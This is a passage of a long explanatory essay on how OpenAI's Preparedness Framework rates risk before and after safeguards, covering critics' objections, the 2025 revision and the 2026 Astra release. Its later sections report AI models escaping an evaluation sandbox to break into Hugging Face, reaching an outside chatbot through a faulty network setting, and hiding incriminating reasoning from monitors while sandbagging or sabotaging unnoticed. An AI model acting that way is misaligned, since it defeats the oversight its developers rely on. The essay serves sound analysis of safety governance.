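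The terms of this work also limit what the public can learn from it. Assessors sign nondisclosure agreements and need OpenAI's approval to publish, as METR did in the gpt-oss review. OpenAI offers to pay them, but payment never depends on the results. Some later work examined OpenAI's own evidence more closely. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the test results for GPT-5 were not misleading. The answers came from OpenAI, but they gave METR specific claims it could hold the company to. By 2026, METR was also reviewing developers' own risk assessments, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

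It's hard to say whether OpenAI broke its audit promise. It may have commissioned a confidential audit, and the framework set no schedule, so OpenAI could also argue that none was due yet. The audits in the framework's two example scenarios concerned High and Critical models, which OpenAI never reported having. But a reader in 2023 would reasonably have expected someone outside the company to check at least one Scorecard, and there is no public sign that anyone did. So the promise does little to answer the complaint that OpenAI chose the safeguards, tested them and graded the results itself.

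### Training until the test stops failing

OpenAI didn't say which safeguards would be enough to lower a rating, and Wasil thought much of the framework's value depended on this. Under a loose approach, he wrote, OpenAI could fine-tune a dangerous model until PhD students could no longer jailbreak it into giving them weapon designs. Under a strict approach, it could stop until it understood how its models work far better than anyone did at the time. Both would apply safeguards to a High model, but only the strict approach would give much confidence that the model was no longer dangerous.

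Wasil was particularly worried about "gradient updates against the evals test suite", and pointed readers to a fuller discussion by John Wentworth. A gradient update is a small adjustment to a model's weights during training. A company could take the questions a model failed, train it to respond differently, and repeat this until it passed. Wasil asked OpenAI to say so explicitly if it agreed that this wouldn't be enough.

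Mowshowitz raised the same problem in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, numbering the levels from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical). He could accept a rule that relied on safeguards to bring a model down to "a robust 2.0", meaning that it met the intent of the Medium rating as well as its formal criteria. He objected to a 2.9 that just avoided the High threshold, and even more to a company that would "effectively do gradient descent on our metrics until we technically pass them". The framework had only four levels, so a 2.0 and a 2.9 would both appear as Medium on the Scorecard.

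SaferAI described how this might happen during training. In what it called the naive method, a company tests a model as it trains. If the model crosses a threshold, the company goes back to the last saved copy, changes something such as the mix of training data, and resumes training. SaferAI expected these changes to be shallow, because dangerous abilities would probably appear late in training, when what a model fundamentally knows is hard to change.

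Repeated testing also makes a misleading pass more likely. Suppose a company tries ten versions of its safeguards, all inadequate, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing because the test happens to miss its weakness. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one does, the company may sincerely believe it works. The company could check by testing that version on new questions that weren't used to choose it. If the new test were equally good, the version would again have only a 10% chance of passing. OpenAI planned to use the same evaluations for both ratings and didn't promise to keep any in reserve.

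SaferAI also worried that this kind of selection could produce a model just below High in every category, which might be more dangerous than one slightly above High in a single category. OpenAI took a model's overall level from its highest category, so it would have rated the model just below High in all four as safer. SaferAI also thought the process might favor models that perform worse in tests than in use, including ones that deliberately hide what they can do. This second worry is more speculative, since a model may also fail a test for ordinary reasons.

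OpenAI's best reply is that its framework already ruled out such a shallow fix. OpenAI said it would look for the "worst known case" after mitigation too, so a tester who followed the policy would try new wording, role-play and other tricks. A model that had only learned to refuse the original questions should then fail. Stein-Perlman read the policy as even stricter, with OpenAI fine-tuning a model for dangerous abilities and then testing versions of it with and without mitigations. The safeguards would then have to work even on a model trained to have those abilities. The framework doesn't clearly require this, because it refers only to testing "models after they have safety mitigations in place".

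So a company that trained against the test and then reported the better score would be breaking the policy. But worst-case testing only works if the testers search hard and well. Mowshowitz argued that no small team, however skilled, can find everything that internet users will find after release, and that thresholds should allow for this. OpenAI's 0% scores on its biological threat questions give limited reassurance, since it reported no jailbreak attempts on them.

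The original argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. OpenAI could have given a very capable model an undeserved Medium rating if its testers missed a weakness or its leadership read weak evidence generously, and no outsider could have stopped it. But it could not have done so knowingly without breaking its own policy. The rule thus depended heavily on the company's skill and good faith, and Mowshowitz made the same point when he wrote that the framework relied on people "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics". None of OpenAI's releases seems to have needed safeguards to bring a High model down to Medium, so the argument describes what the company could have done, not what it is known to have done.

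### The case for counting safeguards

A model can cause harm through what users get it to do or through what it does on its own. Knowledge that nobody can extract from a model doesn't help a terrorist. If a release rule is meant to prevent harm from release, it makes sense to judge the product people will use, with its safeguards.

A model might be able to help a virologist design a vaccine and use much of the same knowledge to help someone design a pathogen. If OpenAI had based release on the pre-mitigation rating, it could never have offered such a model to anyone once it was rated High, even with identity checks, filters and human review. The public would have lost the vaccine research, and the company would have had little commercial reason to improve its safeguards because better ones would not have let it release anything more.

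Such a rule would also tempt a company to game its capability tests rather than its safeguard tests. The company could release a more capable model only if it found the model less capable than it seemed, so it would have a reason to test half-heartedly, which outsiders would struggle to detect. OpenAI's rule had some of the same problem, since a model rated Medium before mitigation needed no further safeguards. But OpenAI could also release a High model by adding safeguards that lowered its rating, so it had less reason to avoid discovering that a model was High.

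OpenAI kept the underlying principle when it revised the framework in 2025. In the revised version, OpenAI says it uses "threat models that take our safeguards into account" to judge whether severe harm could occur in deployment. According to OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group now assesses residual risk after reading separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. Stein-Perlman was otherwise very critical of the revision, but wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it showed clearer thinking about how tests and mitigations fit together.

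Critics of the 2023 version also mostly accepted counting safeguards, at least for release. Wasil asked OpenAI to describe which safeguards would be sufficient, but didn't ask it to stop counting them. Mowshowitz would accept safeguards that robustly reduced the risk to Medium. He also thought limiting release to trusted parties could work for CBRN and perhaps cybersecurity. He didn't think it could work for persuasion or autonomy unless the group was very small and the company took measures such as keeping the model off any network.

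Mowshowitz objected most strongly to the rule that would let OpenAI continue developing a model rated Critical before mitigation if safeguards brought it down to High. "You do not get to count your mitigations anymore", he replied, unless they were in place without interruption. He argued that a model at that level may be dangerous during training, before anyone has added or tested its safeguards. For example, if it can persuade almost anyone of anything, the employees who read its test answers are already at risk.

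*Scaling AI Safely*, a policy report from the Federation of American Scientists, made a related point about autonomy, where one definition of Critical is a model able to copy itself out of OpenAI's systems. The report argued that such a model could also escape all its other mitigations, and that a more robust policy would forbid training or even possessing a model close to that level. Better security could prevent the escape, but OpenAI would have to forecast correctly when the model would become able to escape and have the security in place before then.

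These objections are convincing because the case for counting safeguards assumes that the company controls the model and how people use it. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that refuses questions on pathogens, but much weaker for a model that may be able to manipulate its testers or escape.

### Were the thresholds too high?

Critics often made three complaints together: that OpenAI set its thresholds too high, could credit safeguards too readily, and left too much to its leadership's discretion. These complaints call for different remedies. For example, if a model correctly rated Medium can still cause a catastrophe, the threshold is too high, and basing release on the pre-mitigation rating wouldn't fix that.

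Stein-Perlman thought this was the main problem. He initially welcomed the framework, but a day later he added that the High and Critical thresholds were "way too high" and mostly retracted his praise. He thought a system could very plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category, which would be a "fatal flaw" in such a policy. He invited counterarguments and still preferred the framework to having none.

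Others objected to particular thresholds:

- **Autonomy.** OpenAI could use a High model internally, and Wasil saw a substantial chance that such a model would speed up AI research enough to start an uncontrolled cycle of self-improvement. He wanted a lower threshold or specific precautions for internal use.
- **Biology.** SaferAI called it unacceptable to train a model that could help an undergraduate make a biological weapon under the security OpenAI had at the time.
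- **Cybersecurity.** Mowshowitz imagined a model that let many more people carry out serious attacks but needed repeated human help. It would fall short of High because OpenAI's definition required the model to work without human intervention, yet he doubted that releasing it would obviously be responsible.

Mowshowitz thought the cybersecurity scale was relatively good and the CBRN levels were messy rather than clearly too high or too low. He was mostly comfortable with releasing a model that was exactly Medium, but he worried about allowing the release of any model that hadn't reached High in internal tests, since it might be just below that threshold or have abilities the tests had missed.

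A safety buffer would help with that. Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic designed its tests to trigger slightly below the ability level that concerned it, and he suggested that OpenAI treat a model as High once it came close to High. OpenAI promised to forecast dangerous abilities but had no real equivalent of this buffer.

Judging whether a threshold is too high requires knowing how much harm a model just below it could cause. Trials could measure how much such a model helps novices with realistic work, including the laboratory steps that written tests leave out. SaferAI proposed using specific scenarios to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from a model's abilities. In its example, an employee leaks a model and a terrorist uses it to create a biological threat that kills 1% of the population. Analysts would estimate the chance of the leak from data on comparable companies and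 ask experts about the steps for which no data exist. Even an estimate as wide as 0.1% to 1% would be more informative than a rating of "High".

People who agreed on all of these estimates could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and therefore about the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists wanted developers to state how much risk they would accept as clearly as they could, preferably in numbers, and observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had done so. It also acknowledged that if developers were too precise too early, they might satisfy an outdated checklist instead of using their judgment.

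### Were safeguards credited too readily?

This complaint is that a model that is High without safeguards gets a Medium rating because of safeguards that don't really work. Unlike the complaint about thresholds, it applies specifically to the post-mitigation rating. It would be correct if people who didn't help design the safeguards could regularly get High-level help from models that OpenAI had rated Medium after mitigation.

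The best evidence would come from having a skilled team that gains nothing from a pass run new tests, then comparing the results with what users manage to do after release. If OpenAI's ratings were reliable, serious failures should be rare and should not be concentrated among requests only slightly different from OpenAI's test questions. OpenAI could also publish how many versions of its safeguards it tried before one passed, which would show how much the result depended on selecting a version that passed.

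The right test depends on the danger. For the persuasive model in OpenAI's mock Scorecard, Mowshowitz suggested adding tests of harmless persuasion, which the model would have no reason to refuse. If the model could still persuade people to keep a gratitude journal or drink more water, he wouldn't trust that it couldn't persuade them to buy Coca-Cola.

Wasil objected more broadly that a model that can develop new biological weapons probably has powerful scientific reasoning, which remains even if the company adjusts the model to no longer do that task. He thought OpenAI should keep its categories but also require safeguards based on a model's general abilities. One could test his concern, for example, by asking the adjusted model to solve similar problems in a field that the adjustment didn't cover. If it performed as well as before, the reduced rating would reflect a narrow change.

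OpenAI's published record can't settle this complaint, because it has no case of a model rated High before safeguards and Medium after them. Later jailbreaks of other models show that safeguards can fail, but not how OpenAI would have rated those models under its 2023 rules.

### Did OpenAI have too much discretion?

Discretion would be a problem even with sensible thresholds and excellent safeguards, because company leaders could still ignore their own experts. The Federation of American Scientists was concerned about vague wording combined with costly obligations. If reasonable people can disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" means, and a High rating delays a product, a company has an incentive to choose the more convenient interpretation. The Federation credited OpenAI with taking the risks seriously and considered its promise to fine-tune models for worst-case tests a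 costly signal of this. But it wanted more precise thresholds and more public results, and noted that OpenAI had not committed to publishing its Scorecards.

Mowshowitz observed that the framework had no veto points, so OpenAI would decide to proceed with a release in the same way as it would decide to halt one. He wanted a risky step to require approval from the Preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board. He compared the lack of vetoes to the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but couldn't prevent. Wasil proposed, more narrowly, giving a veto to the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the Preparedness team.

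A reader of Wasil's essay questioned whether this would help, because a company may choose a different kind of person for a position that carries a veto, perhaps someone less cautious or independent. A perceptive adviser who has to persuade the CEO might be better than a compliant one who could block a release but never sees a reason to. This is a good objection when leadership appoints the people who hold the veto, as it appointed the advisory group's members and chair. It is weaker against SaferAI's suggestion of adding members from outside the company, although their independence would also depend on who selected them.

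Judging whether OpenAI misused its discretion would mean looking at particular decisions. It would help to know how often the advisory group disagreed with the Preparedness team, how often leadership changed a proposed rating, and whether those changes mostly made release easier. Another check would be to give the same test results to two panels that didn't know each other's conclusions. If one rated a model Medium and the other rated it High, the definitions would be leaving too much to judgment, even if everyone involved was honest.

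Some of this evidence should exist, because OpenAI said in 2023 that it would document its reports and decisions and share them with the board and, with some redactions, its staff. An independent auditor with access to those records could have compared the testers' findings with leadership's decisions.

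## What replaced the two ratings at OpenAI

OpenAI's April 2025 revision replaced the two ratings with a finding about capability and a separate judgment about safeguards. The company first decides whether a model has reached High or Critical capability in a category. If it has, the company decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Safeguards no longer change a model's level. The pathogen model from the opening example would still be High after OpenAI taught it to refuse, but the company could release it if it judged the safeguards good enough.

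### From test scores to a release decision

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every model the framework covers. For each test, it sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous capability. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report, which is a new name for the Scorecard according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red teaming by experts. A score above the indicative threshold isn't conclusive, because the group also considers how sound the tests were.

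If a model is High, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways this release could lead to severe harm, match each with safeguards, give evidence that the safeguards work and assess the remaining risk. For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses a way to measure it and an "efficacy threshold" it should reach.

To show that malicious users won't cause severe harm, OpenAI can argue that these users can't get dangerous help from the model, that its monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI needs at least one of these arguments for every plausible known route to harm. It separately assesses the harm that a misaligned model might cause on its own. For that risk, OpenAI might argue that the model can't act autonomously, or that human and AI overseers would stop it.

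The advisory group weighs both reports and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose different conditions. OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision, and the board can still reverse it.

The requirements at High differ by category:

| Category | High | Required at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human help |
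| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Develops exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and executes novel attacks from a bare goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant | Security controls | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

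In all three categories, OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's list of changes omits one to the biology thresholds. In 2023, a model was rated High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. The new High threshold covers only novices and known threats, and the Critical threshold covers experts only if the novel threat is "highly dangerous". On a literal reading, a model that helps an expert design a new but less dangerous agent now meets neither threshold. OpenAI could reply that such an agent wouldn't cause severe harm as it defines the term, but in 2023 it counted even weak new threats because a catastrophic one may follow.

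OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not meet the criteria for severe harm, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Nuclear and radiological threats became a research topic without thresholds. In cybersecurity, however, the new rules are broader. The 2023 deployment rule covered only releases outside the company, but a model that is High in cybersecurity now needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely in-house.

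### Why OpenAI changed the method

OpenAI had planned to produce the post-mitigation rating by re-running capability evaluations on a model with safeguards. In its list of changes, it called this a "flawed approach". The criticism is fair. Deep research scored 0% on most of the biological threat questions because it refused to answer them, which gave little indication of what a persistent attacker could get from it. No test of this kind could measure the effect of a ban either.

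OpenAI also wrote that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. For example, a developer can make a capable model safer by controlling who uses it and for what. The old scale described abilities, so it had no good way to record that kind of improvement.

OpenAI also had practical reasons for the change. Until then, it had relied mainly on its models' limited capabilities as evidence that they were safe to release. But it expected to need safeguards soon, which take planning across many teams to build, and it was releasing models more often. Under the new rules, one Safeguards Report can cover several releases, and a new model needs further work only if it might raise risks that the existing report doesn't address.

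OpenAI's explanation for dropping the lower levels is weaker. It said that Low and Medium "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. That is right for capability, because none of the 2023 rules treated a Low model differently from a Medium one. But the deployment rule required safeguards to bring a High model down to Medium, a target OpenAI hadn't needed yet.

### What OpenAI gained and gave up

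The clearest gain is in how OpenAI can assess safeguards outside the model. If it offers a High biology model only to vetted vaccine laboratories, it can now argue directly that they won't misuse it. It can also test the parts of its service that enforce such limits. OpenAI's sample measures include how many accounts a red team can open without detection, how quickly human monitors act and how long the company takes to patch a known jailbreak. OpenAI also proposes to measure a red team's success relative to the resources it used. This is close to the measure of effort that the UK AI Security Institute recommends and that the 2023 framework lacked.

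What OpenAI gave up was a stated level of safety. The two release rules for a High model compare as follows:

2023: release only if the level after safeguards ≤ Medium

2025: release only if the remaining risk ≤ ε

OpenAI has not published a value or a unit for ε. In the invented example of a service that bans users after five attempts, an attacker had a 14% chance of success with a dangerous task. Under the 2023 rule, a critic could ask whether a model that gives this much help still fits the definition of Medium, but the 2025 rule gives the critic no definition to consult. It counts safeguards as sufficient if the advisory group is confident that they are and leadership agrees.

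The loss was limited, because Medium was vague and a company that wanted to release a model could probably have described it as Medium. Still, OpenAI would have had to make that claim in public, where outsiders could compare it with the published description. OpenAI could restore much of this public check by publishing the efficacy thresholds for its safeguards before testing them.

In the revision, OpenAI also promised to publish its capability results and its reasons for major releases and, for models above High, information about their safeguards, with redactions where necessary. In 2023 it had not committed to publishing its Scorecards. But the revision weakened its promise of independent audits to a promise to work with outside testers when it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

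### Critics of the revision

Stein-Perlman found the new structure clearer than the old one, but in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because people with very different levels of assurance could call a risk sufficiently minimized. Someone who is 80% sure that a set of filters will stop terrorists might say so, and so might someone who is 99.9% sure, though the first is two hundred times as likely to be wrong. He was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially in cybersecurity, and noted that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical models.

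He also pointed out that only cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment, which is true of the formal requirements. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment as a "potential response" for any model that is High in any category, but does not make this a requirement.

Mowshowitz had objected that nobody could veto a release under the 2023 framework. The 2025 revision left this almost unchanged, since leadership may still act without the advisory group and appoints its members. He had also objected to counting safeguards once a model reached Critical, because the model might be dangerous before anyone had tested them. The revision partly addressed this by committing OpenAI to stop developing such a model until it knew what safeguards would be adequate. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could have continued as soon as safeguards brought the rating down to High.

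Coggins and co-authors (2025) reached a harsher conclusion, stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. Using a method from affordance theory, which studies what an object or a text lets people do, they sorted the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. They also compared the risks the framework covers with a large catalog of AI risks compiled at MIT. They found that OpenAI requests evaluation of only a small minority of those risks, encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities and allows its CEO to release more dangerous ones.

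The last finding follows from leadership's power to reject the advisory group's advice. The finding about Medium models takes some interpretation because OpenAI had deleted that level, but it is accurate in substance, since the framework requires no additional safeguards for a model below High. The paper's title sets a high standard for a voluntary policy, though. A company that can rewrite its own rules can't use them to guarantee anything, but the rules may still change what its staff do.

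### If a rival releases first

In 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, and it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it announces the change publicly, and if its own safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it.

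There is a reasonable case for relaxing safeguards when a rival releases a model without them. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from that model, strict filters on OpenAI's model stop few attackers and still get in the way of legitimate users.

However, the conditions are weaker than they look. Being more protective than a rival with no safeguards requires very little, and the test of overall risk becomes easier to pass as other companies become more careless. Suppose a rival's model already causes 100 units of expected harm a year and OpenAI's relaxed version would add 3. OpenAI might call that 3% increase insignificant, but if five companies each added 3 units on the same reasoning, the total would rise by 15. The gpt-oss researchers gave a similar warning about open models.

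Apart from the clause, the advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the duty to announce an adjustment doesn't clearly apply to those judgments. OpenAI could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without formally using the clause. It doesn't mention the clause in its public accounts of how it prepared GPT-6 Astra for release.

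### The first releases at High

Biology was the first area in which OpenAI used the new process for a High model. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, OpenAI described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The following month it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice create a threat.

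This precaution addressed an earlier criticism from Stein-Perlman, who had suggested that OpenAI treat a model as High once it came close to that rating, since tests can miss abilities. The 2025 framework doesn't require such a buffer, but judging safeguards separately makes one easier to adopt. OpenAI could apply the safeguards for a High model without first establishing whether the agent was High. Under the 2023 rules, it would also have had to decide whether those safeguards lowered the agent's rating to Medium.

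Cybersecurity followed about half a year later. *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg report (Coulton, 2025), says that in December 2025 the company said it was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were also High.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests on OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks. With that refusal rate, it would have been hard to rate the model Medium based on its refusals alone. Under the 2025 rule, OpenAI could also count other layers of protection, including classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Counting them is sensible, but the refusal rate alone doesn't show how often an attacker would get past all of the layers together, which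 was the figure that mattered for release.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. In July, during an internal evaluation, other OpenAI models had escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

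On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. In OpenAI's tests, the model scored 100% on a benchmark that asks for working exploits of known flaws. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a newer set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on that set, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser's sandbox and take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

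OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post and released the model two days later. It gave four main kinds of evidence:

- **Refusals.** Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Access.** Advanced cybersecurity work was open at first only to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to extend it to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.
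- **Alignment.** OpenAI placed tempting but forbidden targets in very hard hacking tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.
- **Monitoring.** Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop it automatically.

The refusal rate is a large improvement, but the model still fails to refuse 8.5% of the time, which matters when an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would succeed at least once about 36% of the time. In practice they aren't independent, and the filters would stop some of them, so the 36% figure only illustrates how much depends on the other layers of protection.

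One of those layers had become less reliable. OpenAI monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI took the trend seriously but stressed that the model had mostly done this when instructed to, and that it broke security rules less often than its predecessor. The advisory group had to decide whether better alignment made up for poorer monitoring, and the framework has no guidance on how to weigh the two.

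### What the 2023 rules would have required

Astra was probably Critical by the 2023 definition too. One route to Critical under that definition involved exploits for unknown flaws in all software, which OpenAI later narrowed to many hardened critical systems. The other route, novel attacks devised from only a goal, stayed the same. OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns the first route. If Astra had been only High by the 2023 definition, the release rule would still have applied, but the rule on further development and the alignment condition would not have.

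Assuming that it was Critical, the old rules and the company's actions compare as follows:

| 2023 requirement | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Have stronger security in place by the time the model reaches the level | Tightened security after finding that Astra might already be Critical, and was still moving work to the stricter environments on August 18 |
| Develop the model further only if safeguards bring it down to High | Paused the work that fell short of its new security requirements and continued some of the rest, without stating a level after safeguards |
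| Have dependable evidence that the model won't start Critical-level tasks unasked | Published alignment tests before release, but continued some training while it gathered evidence |
| Release the model only at Medium or below after safeguards | Released it after judging the remaining risk sufficiently small, without stating a level |

The last row matters most because OpenAI would have had to rate a Critical model Medium after mitigation to release Astra under the 2023 framework. That rating would mean that, with its safeguards on, Astra does no more than make attackers markedly more productive. OpenAI could have argued for it, since most customers would get refusals when they asked for an attack, and the framework let OpenAI count limits on access as mitigation. But OpenAI had also promised to look for the worst known case after mitigation. A jailbreak that gets Astra to build an exploit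 for an unknown flaw would give an attacker help well above Medium, and in OpenAI's own tests the model itself did not refuse 8.5% of requests.

Read strictly, the old rule would therefore have required OpenAI to hold Astra back until the filters and monitors had closed that gap, or to offer it only to vetted users, though a lenient reading would have allowed its release. Under the 2025 rule, OpenAI did not have to choose between the two readings in public. Some of OpenAI's evidence was better than anything the old Scorecard could include, particularly on alignment, where the company published the kind of test results that the 2023 condition called for but OpenAI's own example scenario had left out.

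### Two promises about Critical models

In April 2025, OpenAI said that before a model reached Critical, it expected to update the framework and would halt further development until it had specified Critical standards.

On August 7, OpenAI paused only the internal Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on August 18, reports that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also paused many other Astra workloads, but some training and evaluation continued under the new controls. It later described the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident. It restarted the large run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

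OpenAI could argue that its promise applied only once a model was Critical. By September 1, the company had said that such a model's safeguards must stop attackers from using it for severe attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. On this narrow reading, OpenAI had specified its requirements just in time and did not need to halt.

The defense isn't very convincing. The same framework says that models *forecast* to reach Critical need additional safeguards during development, and from August 7 OpenAI thought Astra might already have reached that level. Its September 1 publication also described the protections for only one model. For High models, the framework has an appendix of security practices and sample safeguards, with ways of testing them. OpenAI has published no equivalent for Critical. It made a real sacrifice by slowing down considerably,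 but it did not "halt further development" as an ordinary reader would have understood the phrase.

OpenAI had said it expected to revise the framework first, but it released Astra on September 3 under the April 2025 version, quoting its Critical threshold word for word. This did not strictly break a commitment, because OpenAI had stated only an expectation. But the sections on Critical models were the unfinished part of the policy, and OpenAI had planned to finish them in that revision.

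### The unfinished rewrite

By then, OpenAI was rewriting the framework. It told reporters on August 18 that it was doing so because models were reaching the critical thresholds described in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its own post that day, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to combine safeguards for training and release.

The Hugging Face incident shows why training needed more attention. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. It was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize risk during development only for Critical models. For models that are High in cybersecurity, it requires security controls during development, but safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal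 deployment. The misalignment requirement might therefore not cover a model that OpenAI was only testing, even though such a model could still attack another company.

OpenAI has since described much of what a new framework might contain. In August, it said that it now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead at about 20% of computing. OpenAI's more precise figure is 20% of the inference computing being monitored. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

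A second incident soon tested these arrangements. On September 20, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If the alert was in the most urgent class, the company missed its own 30-minute limit. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It has since built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though people still need time to decide whether to give one.

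On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an aspiration for now. The 2025 framework asks for a Safeguards Report before a release, so the proposal would move a similar requirement much earlier.

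*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, a model must pass a review of its behavior and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. During internal use, employees may connect the model to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code as part of their daily work. At that stage, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After release, it adds investigations that can link suspicious activity across several accounts.

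This keeps the basic 2025 approach of assessing a model and its safeguards separately, but repeats both assessments at each stage. The summary gives no measure of how safe a model must be to pass.

None of these documents is a new Preparedness Framework, and neither is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. In announcing it, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. As of late November 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the promised rewrite.

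California sued OpenAI on November 16, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state still has to prove these allegations. They concern a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so neither the 2023 nor the 2025 version of OpenAI's rule about when a model is safe enough for customers would address them.

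## How other developers and regulators treat risk before and after safeguards

Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are good enough, but they judge the safeguards differently. Microsoft and Meta require a low enough risk level after safeguards, much as OpenAI did under its 2023 rules. Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable without assigning it a level, which is closer to OpenAI's 2025 method. Anthropic doesn't assign a level either, and since February 2026 it has weighed the remaining risk against the benefits of its models.

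### Microsoft and Meta: a level after safeguards

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which is unrelated to the OpenAI document of the same name, comes closest to OpenAI's old scheme. Microsoft gives a model a "pre-mitigation score" of low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability. It then adds safeguards and evaluates the model again to check that it rates low or medium. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI's 2023 rules were looser, since they let the company keep developing a model that stayed at High after safeguards.

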